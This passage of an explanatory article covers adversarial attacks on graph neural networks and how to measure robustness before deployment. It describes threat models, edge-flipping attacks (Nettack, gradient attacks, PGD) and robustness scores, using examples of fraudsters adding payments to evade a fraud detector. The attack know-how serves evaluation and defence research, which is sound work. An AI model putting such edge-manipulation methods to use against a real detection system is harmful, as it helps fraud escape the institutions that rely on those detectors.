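# Adversarial robustness of graph representation learning and how to measure it before deployment

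## Graph models and the ways their input can be manipulated

Graph representation learning uses machine learning to turn networks into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model can use to make predictions. The network may consist of bank accounts and payments, scientific papers and citations, or atoms and chemical bonds. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which the predictions stay correct when someone deliberately alters the network, for example by opening a few fake accounts or sending a payment to a carefully chosen stranger.

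In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented what they called the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features. They reasoned that a model that bases each prediction on several connected nodes might be harder to fool than one that uses a single record. But because information also travels along the edges, one manipulated node could spoil the predictions for many others. Their experiments supported the second possibility, as accuracy dropped significantly after only a few changes.

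Fraudsters and spammers, for example, have a motive to make such changes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of fraudsters who fake connections to several high-credit customers to evade a fraud detector, and spammers who create followers so that a recommender spreads fake news. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), robustness is a basic requirement in fraud detection and network security because adversaries there keep adapting.

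### Graphs and graph models

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a payment network, each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that have exchanged money. For N accounts, the adjacency matrix A is an N × N table whose entry A_ij is 1 if accounts i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, X, has one row per account and holds the node features, such as the account's age or its average transfer. The labels y give the class of each account, here "legitimate" or "fraudulent". A bank usually knows the labels of only a small share of the accounts. Benchmarks are set up in a similar way. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subject classes, and trained on 20 labelled papers per class, about 5% of the nodes.

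Node classification assigns a label to each node. Link prediction estimates whether two nodes should have an edge between them, for instance whether two members of a social network are friends in real life. Graph classification assigns a single label to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Most published attacks and defences concern node classification.

Three families of model matter here, and one of them learns vectors from random walks. DeepWalk, which Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, adapted from language processing, starts at a node, moves to a random neighbour, then to a random neighbour of that one, and so on for a fixed number of steps. The sequence of visited nodes takes the place of a sentence. Each node u has a vector f(u), and training adjusts the vectors until a node's vector predicts which nodes occur within a few steps of it on the walks. In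 the notation of Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, the probability that node v turns up near node u is

$$\Pr(v \mid u) = \frac{\exp(f(v)\cdot f(u))}{\sum_{w \in V} \exp(f(w)\cdot f(u))}$$

where V is the set of all nodes. Nodes with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, and an ordinary classifier then predicts labels from those vectors. The node2vec method biases the walks. Walks that stay close to the starting node tend to capture its role, for example as a hub, while walks that wander off tend to capture the community to which it belongs. Neither method uses X when it learns the vectors, so an attacker has to work through the connections.

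A graph neural network (GNN) uses A and X together. It computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the vectors of the node's neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a simple GNN and the usual undefended baseline in robustness research. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

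Here H^(l) holds one row per node after l layers, and H^(0) is simply X. The matrix Ã is A plus the identity matrix, which links every node to itself so that its own features count too. D̃ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each node, including the link to itself. Training determines the weight matrix W^(l), and σ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers by zero. For a single node v the step before the multiplication by W comes down to

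$$a_v = \sum_{u \in N_v} \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_v|}}$$

where N_v contains v and its neighbours and h_u is the current vector of node u. This is a weighted sum, and the weights often do not add up to 1, but the literature calls it a mean, as Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, remark. A typical GCN has two such layers, and the second one turns the result into class probabilities. Each prediction therefore depends on the node's neighbours and on their neighbours, the "two-hop neighbourhood", and on nothing further away.

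Knowledge graph embeddings, the third family, assign a vector to each entity and relation in a collection of facts, such as (Paris, capital of, France), so that true facts score higher than false ones.

Averaging over neighbours helps if the neighbours resemble each other. Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, and heterophily is their tendency to have different labels. Citation networks are homophilic because papers mostly cite other papers on the same subject. A payment network in which fraudsters deal mainly with their victims would be heterophilic, at least around the fraudsters. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed as homophilic test cases and the Chameleon and Squirrel networks as heterophilic ones.

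Models also differ in the data available during training. In transductive learning, the training graph already contains the nodes whose labels the model must predict, with their features and edges but without their labels, as in Kipf and Welling's experiments on citation networks. In inductive learning, those nodes are absent during training, and the model must handle nodes or whole graphs that arrive later. For example, a bank might use last month's model to score accounts opened this morning. A GCN can do this because its weight matrices do not refer to particular nodes. DeepWalk stores a separate vector for every node, so it needs new walks and further training to produce a vector for a new node.

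### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Jin and colleagues write the attacker's problem as an optimisation, and most of the vocabulary of the field falls out of it:

$$\min_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \; \sum_{u \in V_t} \ell_{atk}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})_u,\, y_u\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{train}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

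The attacker looks for an altered graph Ĝ in a set Φ(G) of permitted graphs. The function ℓ_atk is small when the model's prediction for node u is wrong, and the negative of the ordinary training loss can serve as this function. The model has weights θ* after training on some graph G'.

V_t is the set of nodes whose predictions the attacker wants to spoil. A targeted attack aims at one or a few nodes. A global attack, which many papers call "untargeted", aims at all test nodes to reduce overall accuracy.

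The training graph, G', distinguishes evasion attacks from poisoning attacks. In an evasion attack, G' is the original graph, and the attacker manipulates the data after training. In a poisoning attack, G' is the altered graph, so the model learns from corrupted data. Poisoning is usually harder to compute because every candidate change requires retraining the model. The distinction is less clear in transductive learning. Zügner and colleagues argue that pure evasion is unrealistic there, since the test nodes already take part in training and the operator will train on the graph as the attacker left it.

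The set Φ(G) contains the permitted changes and the budget. An attacker may add or remove edges, modify features, or inject new nodes and link them to existing ones. If the nodes carry text, as papers carry abstracts, the attacker may also rewrite the text; *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) allows manipulation of both text and edges. The budget Δ caps the number of changes. For edges and yes-or-no features, Zügner and colleagues require

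$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| \;+\; \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \;\le\; \Delta$$

where X' and A' belong to the altered graph and u < v ensures that each edge counts once. They also restrict where the changes may occur. Every change must touch one of a set of attacker nodes. If the target itself is the only attacker node, the attack is direct. If the target is not among the attacker nodes, it is an influencer attack, as when a fraudster hijacks some accounts in order to change the prediction for another account that he does not control.

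A budget limits the number of changes but doesn't account for how difficult or noticeable each one is. An attacker can easily send one more payment but may be unable to erase a stranger's old payment from the bank's records, yet either change uses one unit of Δ. Zügner and colleagues partly address visibility by accepting an altered graph only if the distribution of the number of edges per node stays statistically close to the original and any newly added features plausibly go together with the node's existing ones.

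An attacker's knowledge determines how much of the optimisation they can carry out. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. Few real attackers do, but the assumption is useful for finding the worst case. A grey-box attacker knows the data and the labels but not the model. They usually train a surrogate model on the same data, compute the attack on the surrogate and apply the result to the real model. This is called a transfer attack. Citation networks fit the grey-box setting well because their links, texts and subjects are public, while the model may be a trade secret. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the model's outputs. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it has to defeat.

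Authors use these terms differently. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a "gray-box" attacker who controls a few computers in an organisation's network and assumes that a GNN monitors the traffic, but who has no training data, cannot see the detector's predictions and cannot alter the features the detector receives. By the definitions above, that attacker knows less than a black-box one. Robustness results against "grey-box attacks" can therefore involve very different attackers, and comparing two such results requires checking what each attacker knew.

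### What one added edge can do

Suppose each account has a single feature, and the model averages this feature over an account and its neighbours. It classifies the account as fraudulent if the mean is positive and legitimate if the mean is negative. Account P has the feature 0.2 and two neighbours, Q with 0.6 and R with 0.4. The mean is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.4, so the model classifies P as fraudulent. P then sends one payment to S, a clearly legitimate account with the feature −2.0, which makes S a neighbour of P. The mean becomes (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 2.0) / 4 = −0.2, so the model now classifies P as legitimate, even though the model and the accounts' features are unchanged.

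If P has twenty neighbours that average 0.5, the same trick fails because the mean moves only from 0.49 to 0.37. P would need six payments to accounts like S instead of one. In general, adding a value z to k values with mean m shifts the mean by (z − m) / (k + 1), so the effect of one edge shrinks as the neighbourhood grows. Well-connected nodes have also proved harder to flip in measurements on real networks.

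Removing edges does not help P in the small example. The mean is 0.3 without Q, 0.4 without R, and 0.2 without either. Deletion is limited to a node's existing neighbours, while an added edge can connect the node to any other in the graph.

*Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the weakness to the use of the mean to aggregate neighbours' features. The paper uses the breakdown point from robust statistics, which is the smallest fraction of bad values that can move a result arbitrarily far. For the mean of n values it is 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible, because one extreme value is enough, while for the median it is 1/2. In the example, the median of P's neighbourhood after the payment to S is 0.3, still on the fraudulent side, and it takes three accounts like S to make it negative. Real features are finite, so the breakdown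 point describes a worst case that no actual graph contains. It also concerns how far the aggregate can move, and a small move is enough to flip a node that was already close to the boundary.

An ordinary test set would not reveal any of this. To measure accuracy, the bank hides the labels of some accounts and compares the model's predictions with them, leaving each account with its existing neighbours. The model is right about P when its neighbours are Q and R, and it may well be right about S too. The failure occurs only if an edge joins P and S, and the graph has no such edge. Test accuracy is an average over neighbourhoods already in the graph, while an attacker chooses the most damaging neighbourhood that could exist. A larger test set from the same graph would only add more existing neighbourhoods. In the largest connected component of Cora, a node has about four neighbours on average,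 and an attacker could connect it to any of more than 2,400 others.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN and tested every possible single-edge change at each node of Cora and Citeseer. For 79.57% of the nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer, adding one edge could change the predicted class. Deleting one edge could do so for only about 14% of the nodes in either network, and all of those nodes could also be flipped by an addition. One of the vulnerable Cora nodes should have been among the safest, because it had twelve edges and every node within two hops belonged to its own class.

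Those percentages assume an attacker who can check each option against the real model. Ngo and colleagues tested six published attack methods that used a surrogate model instead and could change only one edge. The attacks flipped the predictions for between 23% and 36% of the chosen targets on a GCN across Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. These figures are lower, but the difference can't be attributed to the attacker's knowledge of the model alone, because the target nodes also differed. Ngo and colleagues deliberately included the best-connected nodes and those that the model classified most confidently.

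An attack on P can also change the values of its neighbours. If the small example has a second averaging layer, and Q and R have no neighbours other than P, that layer gives Q a value of 0.40 and R a value of 0.35 before the attack. After P pays S, these drop to 0.10 and 0.05 because both now average in P's corrupted value, even though neither account has changed. If P makes one more payment to another account like S, both values turn negative and the model clears all three accounts. If P had five hundred neighbours, the corrupted value would reach all of them. In an actual GCN, the weights on P's existing edges depend on its number of neighbours, so the new edge changes those weights too and has a weaker effect one step further away. Payments made before training can also alter the weight matrices, which all nodes share.

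## What robustness means and how it is scored

In the example with account P, two payments were enough to make the model clear three accounts that it had classified as fraudulent. To compare models, a bank has to turn such failures into a number. The usual one is adversarial accuracy, the lowest accuracy that the model has on any graph within the attacker's budget. In the notation of the threat model,

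$$\mathrm{Acc}_\Delta(f) = \min_{\hat{G} \in \Phi_\Delta(G)} \; \frac{1}{|V_t|} \sum_{u \in V_t} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\hat{G})_u = y_u\big]$$

where Φ_Δ(G) contains every graph that the attacker can reach with at most Δ changes, and 1[·] is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The original graph belongs to Φ_Δ(G), so adversarial accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. For a poisoning attack, f is the model after training on Ĝ.

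The formula describes a global attack, in which the attacker uses a single altered graph against all test nodes. In a targeted attack, the attacker can alter the graph differently for each target, so the minimum moves inside the sum. With the same Δ for each target, the targeted result is lower than or equal to the global result, and the two are not comparable.

The same approach applies to models that label whole graphs. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) replaces each graph with the permitted version that has the smallest margin. The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so it is positive when the prediction is right. A prediction stays correct under every permitted change exactly when the smallest margin is positive.

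### Upper and lower bounds

There are too many possible graphs to find the minimum by trying them all. The nodes of Cora form about 3.7 million pairs, each of which an attacker could connect or disconnect, so two changes already allow 6.7 trillion possible graphs. In practice, researchers bound the minimum instead. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) explains that attacks give upper bounds on robustness and certificates typically give lower bounds.

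An attack produces one permitted graph, so the model's accuracy on that graph is an upper bound on its adversarial accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any permitted graph. A certificate proves that no permitted change can alter a given prediction. Correct predictions that are certified therefore stay correct on every permitted graph, and the share of nodes with such predictions is a lower bound on adversarial accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 840 of 1,000 test nodes correctly, the best known attack leaves 700 correct, and a certificate covers 500 of the correct ones. Its adversarial accuracy is then between 50% and 70%. A stronger attack or a tighter proof could narrow this range.

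The distance between the bounds can be hard to interpret. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) presents a certificate for an ensemble of classifiers trained independently on parts of the graph. To check how tight the certificate was, the paper tested the ensemble on edges from an attack on a single GCN, which barely reduced the ensemble's accuracy. But the attack did not account for the partitioning, so the result doesn't show whether the ensemble is much more robust than the certificate guarantees or whether a better attack would succeed. The paper leaves an attack that accounts for the partitioning to future work.

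Testing random changes gives no useful estimate of either bound. Suppose that 20 of the 2,400 accounts that P could pay would flip its prediction. A noise test that adds one random payment would find P safe more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who picks one of those 20 accounts would succeed every time. The accuracy on any random graph is technically an upper bound, because the graph is a permitted one, but more samples only bring the estimate closer to the average over random changes, which may be far above the minimum. Sampling also gives no lower bound, because accuracy could be lower on a graph that nobody sampled. Noise tests are still useful for faults without an adversary, such as missing records.

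### Scores for models under attack

For targeted attacks, the simplest score is the misclassification rate, the share of target nodes that the model gets wrong after the attack. Ngo and colleagues select only targets that the model classifies correctly beforehand and attack each one separately. Each figure is an average over 750 attacks, with 50 targets, five random splits of the data and three training runs per split.

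The model classifies every target correctly before the attack, so this score doesn't reflect clean accuracy. A model that misclassifies half the nodes in a graph can still have a low misclassification rate on the other half. The score also depends on which nodes the attack targets. Many papers follow Zügner and colleagues in targeting the ten correctly classified nodes with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and twenty random ones. Ngo and colleagues take ten nodes from each of five groups: highest degree (the number of edges at a node), lowest degree, largest margin, smallest margin, and random. Predictions for high-degree nodes are harder to change, so including more of these nodes tends to lower the misclassification rate for the same attack and model.

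An attack's success rate should also be compared with a baseline. Ngo and colleagues included a naive attack that chooses edges from node degrees and features, without a surrogate model. In the evasion setting, with a budget of one edge per target, it flipped a GCN's predictions for 13% of the targets on Cora, roughly half the 26% to 32% that the optimised attacks flipped.

For global attacks, many comparisons use the relative drop in accuracy:

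$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_0 - \mathrm{Acc}_\Delta}{\mathrm{Acc}_0}$$

where Acc_0 is clean accuracy. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs*, use a plain difference, the "adversarial gap", which is the error rate under the worst permitted change minus the ordinary error rate. Both measures can favour poor models. A model that falls from 50% to 45% has a relative drop of 10%, and one that falls from 84% to 70% has a drop of almost 17%, but the second is right far more often even under attack. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a neural network that classifies each node from its own features alone, has no drop at all when an attacker changes edges. *EvA* (2025), which attacks graphs by evolutionary search, includes an MLP as a fully robust baseline for this reason.

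Every score so far depends on a single budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead draw a curve c(b) of accuracy against the budget b. At each budget they run several attacks and keep the lowest accuracy. They also count attacks with smaller budgets, because an attacker need not use the whole budget. The curve therefore never rises as b grows. For global attacks, b is a percentage of the graph's edges and runs up to 15%. For targeted attacks, it is a percentage of the target's degree, so a budget of 70% allows seven changes at a node with ten neighbours.

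The area under the curve would summarise it in one number, but under global attacks accuracy keeps falling at budgets that no realistic attacker has, and any cut-off would be arbitrary. Mujkanovic and colleagues stop where the curve meets the accuracy of an MLP. Beyond that point, the operator would do better to throw the graph away and classify from features alone. They call the area between the curve and the MLP's accuracy the relative area under the curve, or RAUC:

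$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

Here a_MLP is the MLP's accuracy and b_0 is the budget at which the curve reaches that accuracy. The result is then rescaled so that 0% corresponds to an MLP and 100% to perfect accuracy.

Two invented models show what the area adds, without the rescaling. An MLP scores 60%. Model A has a clean accuracy of 84% and falls in a straight line to 60% at a budget of 6% of the edges. Model B starts at 82% and falls in a straight line to 60% at 12%. Both areas are triangles:

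$$\mathrm{RAUC}_A = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 24 \times 6 = 72 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RAUC}_B = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 22 \times 12 = 132$$

Model A is more accurate than B on ordinary test data but less robust. A robustness test with a budget of 0.5% would still favour A, which has 82% accuracy at that budget, compared with 81% for B. The curves cross at a budget of about 0.9%. At 3%, A has 72% and B has 76.5%. At 6%, A is no better than the MLP, while B still has 71%. An operator who is sure that attackers can change very few edges might reasonably choose A, but would need the full curves to make that decision.

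RAUC depends on the strength of the attacks used to compute it. If they miss the most damaging changes, the curve is too high and the area too large. RAUC also depends on the MLP. On a dataset whose features nearly determine the labels, the MLP line is high and even a very robust model has a small unscaled area, so a comparison across datasets is weak evidence about the models. The MLP line is flat only because the attacker changes edges. If the attacker can also change features, the MLP's accuracy falls too, and discarding the graph is no longer a safe fallback.

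Some attacks leave all these scores unchanged. In one experiment, *EvA* searched for changes that reduced the share of nodes for which a certificate holds. The share fell while the model's accuracy stayed the same, so checking accuracy on nodes with known labels would not have revealed the attack. An operator who relies on certificates therefore needs to monitor how many predictions are certified as well as how many are correct.

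### A score without labels

Many systems learn a vector for each node before anyone has decided how the vectors will be used. A company might use the same vectors to classify accounts, predict links and find communities, and it may have no labels when it trains the model. Xu and colleagues propose a score for this situation, the graph representation vulnerability (GRV). It applies to the encoder, the part of the model that turns a graph into vectors.

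The score uses mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. It is zero if the two are independent. If S is a random input (edges and features together) and e(S) its representation, then I(S; e(S)) is the amount of information that the representation contains about the input. GRV is the loss of this information under the worst permitted change:

$$\mathrm{GRV}_\tau(e) = I\big(S; e(S)\big) \;-\; \inf_{S'} \, I\big(S'; e(S')\big)$$

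The attacker can choose any random input S' whose distribution is within distance τ of the original distribution. If the representation contains 5 bits about the clean input and 3 bits under the worst permitted attack, the GRV is 2 bits. A lower GRV means a more robust encoder.

An encoder that assigns the same vector to every input has a GRV of zero, because it has no information to lose. Xu and colleagues therefore train encoders to keep I(S; e(S)) high as well, and stop penalising GRV once it is below a chosen threshold. GRV also weights all information equally. Whether an account is fraudulent is at most one bit of information, so an encoder that loses only that bit and keeps twenty others has a low GRV but is useless for fraud detection.

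Xu and colleagues connect GRV to classification errors with a theorem that they take over from work on images. If all classes are equally common, any classifier that uses the encoder satisfies

$$\text{adversarial risk} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(S; e(S)) - \mathrm{GRV}_\tau(e) + \log 2}{\log |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

where adversarial risk is the probability that some permitted change makes the prediction wrong and |𝒴| is the number of classes. The inequality can show that an encoder is bad but never that it is good, since it limits the risk only from below. It is also weak. With two classes, the right-hand side is never above zero, so the theorem says nothing about a fraud detector. With seven classes, it exceeds zero only if the worst attack leaves less than about 1.8 bits. Xu and colleagues prove much closer links, including an exact formula, but only for artificial cases with two classes, a representation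 that is a single plus or minus sign, and labels that depend on either the edges or the features and not on both.

GRV is also hard to compute, because mutual information with a whole adjacency matrix is intractable. Xu and colleagues replace it with a score for how well a function can tell genuine pairs of node and graph vectors from false ones, and they search for the worst change with an approximate attack. The resulting estimate may be too high or too low, whereas accuracy under an attack is at least a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy. GRV seems most useful as a training objective, or for comparing encoders before any labels exist.

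### When the correct answer changes too

Adversarial accuracy compares the prediction on the altered graph with the original label, which assumes that the label is still right. A person can look at an altered image and confirm that it still shows a cat, but nobody can check a network of thousands of nodes this way. Most nodes also have few edges. If a paper has two citations and the budget is four edge changes, an attacker can remove both citations and add two from another field, and it is no longer clear that the paper belongs to its original subject.

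*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) shows that a perturbation can pass the degree test of Zügner and colleagues and still change how the classes are connected. Suppose one edge joins two nodes of class 0 and another joins two nodes of class 1. Swapping an endpoint of one edge with an endpoint of the other preserves every node's degree, but replaces two edges within classes with two edges between classes. Repeating the swap can turn a homophilic graph into a heterophilic one without changing the degree distribution.

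Gosch and colleagues measured how often the correct answer changes on synthetic graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, for which the best possible classifier is known. The model assigns each new node one of two classes with equal probability and samples its features from a normal distribution around the class mean. It then connects the node to each earlier node with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't. They set p = 0.63% and q = 0.15% in graphs of 1,000 nodes, which gives each node on average about three neighbours of the same class and fewer than one of the other, as in Cora. A parameter K sets the distance between the two class means in standard deviations, and a larger K makes the features more informative.

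Because p and q are known, one can calculate the probability of each class for a new node from its features, its edges and the labels of the other nodes. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no classifier with the same information can be more accurate on average. Each edge to a node of class 1 multiplies the odds for class 1 by about p/q = 4.2, and each edge to a node of class 0 divides them by the same factor. If the features are uninformative and a node has three neighbours of class 1 and one of class 0, the odds for class 1 are about 4.2², or 18 to 1. Adding two edges to class 0 makes the odds even, and adding a third makes class 0 about four times as likely as class 1. Removing an edge to class 1 has the same effect as adding one to class 0.

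Gosch and colleagues added edges from test nodes to nodes of the other class and counted how often the Bayes classifier's prediction changed. The table gives the percentage of test nodes whose prediction changed, for three values of K.

| Edges added to the target | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| As many as its degree | 55.4 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
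| Its degree plus 2 | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |
| *Best accuracy from features alone* | *68.4* | *92.6* | *99.3* |

Changing a few edges has little effect on a node's correct class when the features nearly determine it. But when the graph provides much of the evidence, the edge changes allowed by budgets common in the literature alter the correct class for a large share of nodes. At K = 1 and a budget of the node's degree plus two, even the Bayes classifier would have a targeted adversarial accuracy below 1%, because the usual score counts a changed prediction as an error even when the correct class has changed too.

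Gosch and colleagues define an adversarial example relative to a reference classifier, here the Bayes classifier. The model and the reference must agree on the original graph, and a change to the graph must flip the model's answer but not the reference's. They call a model over-robust when it keeps its answer even though the reference's answer changes. To measure over-robustness, they count how many changes the model withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree and average over the nodes. They then calculate what fraction of this robustness lies beyond the point where the reference changes its answer.

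For a GCN at K = 0.5, this fraction was 30.3% under a weak attack that connects the target to nodes of the other class with similar features. Combining the GCN with label propagation, a method that spreads known labels along the edges, reduced it to 20.9%. Under the stronger attack of Zügner and colleagues, it was 11.4% for the plain GCN. Part of the apparent over-robustness under the weak attack therefore arises because the attack fails to find changes to which the model is sensitive. Correcting for changed answers did not affect the ranking of models under a strong attack but could change it considerably under a weak one, which is another reason to distrust robustness figures from weak attacks.

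### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Researchers who work on images have often argued that a model must give up some accuracy to become robust. Gosch and colleagues prove that this need not happen when a model classifies one new node in a graph whose other labels are all known. Their objective adds a penalty to the ordinary error rate:

$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \big[\lambda_1\,\text{adversarial}(f, g) + \lambda_2\,\text{over-robust}(f, g)\big]$$

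The two terms in brackets are the probabilities that an attacker can turn the graph into an adversarial or an over-robust example for f, with g as the reference. The weights λ, λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or positive. If g is the Bayes classifier, every model that minimises the sum is also a Bayes classifier, whatever the weights.

The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error by definition. It follows the same rule as g, so it has no adversarial or over-robust examples and its penalty is zero. Any classifier that differs from it on graphs with a positive probability has a higher error and a penalty of at least zero, so the sum of the two is higher.

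The theorem needs several assumptions. The model class must include a Bayes classifier, and it is an open question whether common GNNs are expressive enough. Exact ties between classes must have probability zero. The attack must be an evasion attack, so the theorem doesn't cover poisoned training data. Most importantly, robustness must mean agreement with the Bayes classifier. Under the usual definition, which holds the original label fixed, accuracy and robustness conflict sharply on the synthetic graphs. At K = 1, the Bayes classifier correctly classifies 91.7% of clean nodes but has almost no adversarial accuracy at the largest budget in the table. The best classifier that uses only features correctly classifies just 68.4%, but changing edges can't reduce that figure.

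The converse of the theorem is false. Gosch and colleagues consider a classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes answer. It has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions require the classifier to agree with the Bayes classifier on the original graph. Yet it is nearly always wrong if the Bayes classifier is nearly always right. A good robustness score therefore means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

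Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off on real data either. Among the models they attacked on the citation network Cora ML, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have a higher RAUC, unlike A and B in the invented example. They caution that more powerful defences might still show a trade-off. Their result is a correlation among a few models and does not confirm the theorem, which concerns an ideal classifier and a different definition of robustness.

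Real graphs have no known p and q, so nobody can compute their Bayes classifier or measure over-robustness on them directly. They may also have more than two classes, and their edges need not be independent given the classes. The percentages in the table therefore don't transfer to Cora or to a payment network. Gosch and colleagues could only look for a similar pattern. On Cora ML, a GCN's prediction for most test nodes stayed the same after several times as many changes as the node had edges. For nodes with a single edge, the median was more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most stable quarter of the predictions is over-robust and that the vulnerability to attacks comes from the least stable quarter. The test used a variant of their weak attack, so a stronger attack would probably have needed fewer changes to alter the predictions.

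Whether an old label remains correct can also depend on facts outside the graph. If P has committed fraud, the fraud label is still correct even if three payments to honest customers would make the best possible classifier label P honest, so the bank wants the model to keep its answer. But if a criminal takes over an honest customer's account and uses it for fraud, the correct label changes, and a model that keeps the old label will miss the fraud.

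## Attack experiments on trained models

An evasion test leaves the trained model unchanged and searches for a permitted change to the graph that makes the model's predictions wrong. The accuracy on the worst graph found is an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, so the result depends on the search as well as the model. There are too many possible graphs to check them all. In Cora, the attacker can flip any of 3.7 million pairs of nodes, adding the edge if it is absent and removing it if it is present. With 54 flips, about 1% of Cora's 5,429 citations, the number of possible graphs has 284 digits.

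### Greedy attacks

The earliest methods, from 2018, choose one flip at a time. The fast gradient attack (FGA) treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a continuous variable and computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each entry. A single computation therefore scores all 3.7 million pairs. Flipping a pair should raise the loss if the rate is positive for an absent edge or negative for an existing one. Among these pairs, FGA flips the one whose rate is largest in magnitude, then recomputes the gradient on the altered graph and repeats until the budget runs out.

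A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to an edge, but an attack has to add or remove the whole edge. In the averaging model of account P, the payment to S lowers the mean by 0.6, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.8, because the first fraction of an edge has more effect than the last. The gradient only overstates the effect in this model, but in a real GNN with non-linear layers it can have the wrong sign. *EvA* sampled pairs of edges around nodes of Cora ML and found several such cases for each node.

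Nettack, the attack of Zügner and colleagues, avoids gradients by simplifying the model. It removes the non-linear function from a two-layer GCN, so that the two weight matrices merge into one:

$$Z = \hat{A}^2 X W, \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

Row v of Z contains node v's score for each class. The attacker trains W once and then keeps it fixed, so XW is constant and an edge flip affects the target's scores only through the target's row of Â². Nettack can update that row quickly and calculate each candidate flip's exact effect on the simplified model. It applies the flip that most increases the score of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to the original class, then repeats. Finally, the attacker tries the altered graph on the real model, where the effect may be smaller.

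For a single target, a tester who can run the real model needs neither approximation. Greedy brute force tries flipping every node pair that includes the target, runs the model on each altered graph, keeps the most damaging flip and repeats. On Cora, five flips take about 13,500 runs, while checking all sets of five would take about 1.2 quadrillion. If the budget is one edge at the target, the method is guaranteed to find the most damaging flip. Also trying pairs that don't include the target would take up to 3.7 million runs per flip.

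With larger budgets, any method that evaluates flips one by one can miss good combinations. Suppose P's model has two averaging layers and gives P a score of 0.37, which a fraudster wants to lower. An isolated account T has the feature 0.6. Adding an edge between P and T raises P's score to 0.39. Adding only an edge between T and the legitimate account S leaves P's score unchanged, because S is still more than two hops from P. Adding both edges reduces P's score to 0.19, since T now passes on S's strongly negative value. A greedy search would reject each edge on its own and never try the pair.

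### Gradient descent on a relaxed graph

Projected gradient descent (PGD) considers many flips at once. It replaces the yes-or-no decision for each pair with a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that pair:

$$\max_{P} \; L\big(f(A \oplus P,\, X),\, y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad P_{ij} \in [0,1], \quad \sum_{i<j} P_{ij} \le \Delta$$

Here A ⊕ P adds P_ij to the weight of an absent edge and subtracts it from the weight of an existing one, so the model's input has edges with fractional weights. The attack starts with all probabilities at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the loss.

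If a step exceeds the budget Δ, the projection subtracts the same amount from every entry and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. The amount is chosen so that the clipped entries add up to Δ. For example, if the budget is one flip and a step produces the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 1.6. Subtracting 0.25 and clipping gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 1.

The attacker still needs a real graph, so PGD draws random graphs from the final probabilities, discards those that exceed the budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest. In the example, each draw has about a 23% chance of flipping both remaining pairs, which would exceed the budget, and the same chance of flipping neither. The most damaging fractional graph may not be close to an effective real graph, so some of the damage can be lost at this stage. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph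 Neural Networks at Scale*, recommend monitoring the difference in damage between the two graphs.

PGD also needs a number for every pair of nodes. For Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes, an attack takes about 20 GB of memory. For a citation network of 111 million papers, the dense adjacency matrix alone would take 49 petabytes. Geisler and colleagues therefore developed projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a random selection of pairs called a block:

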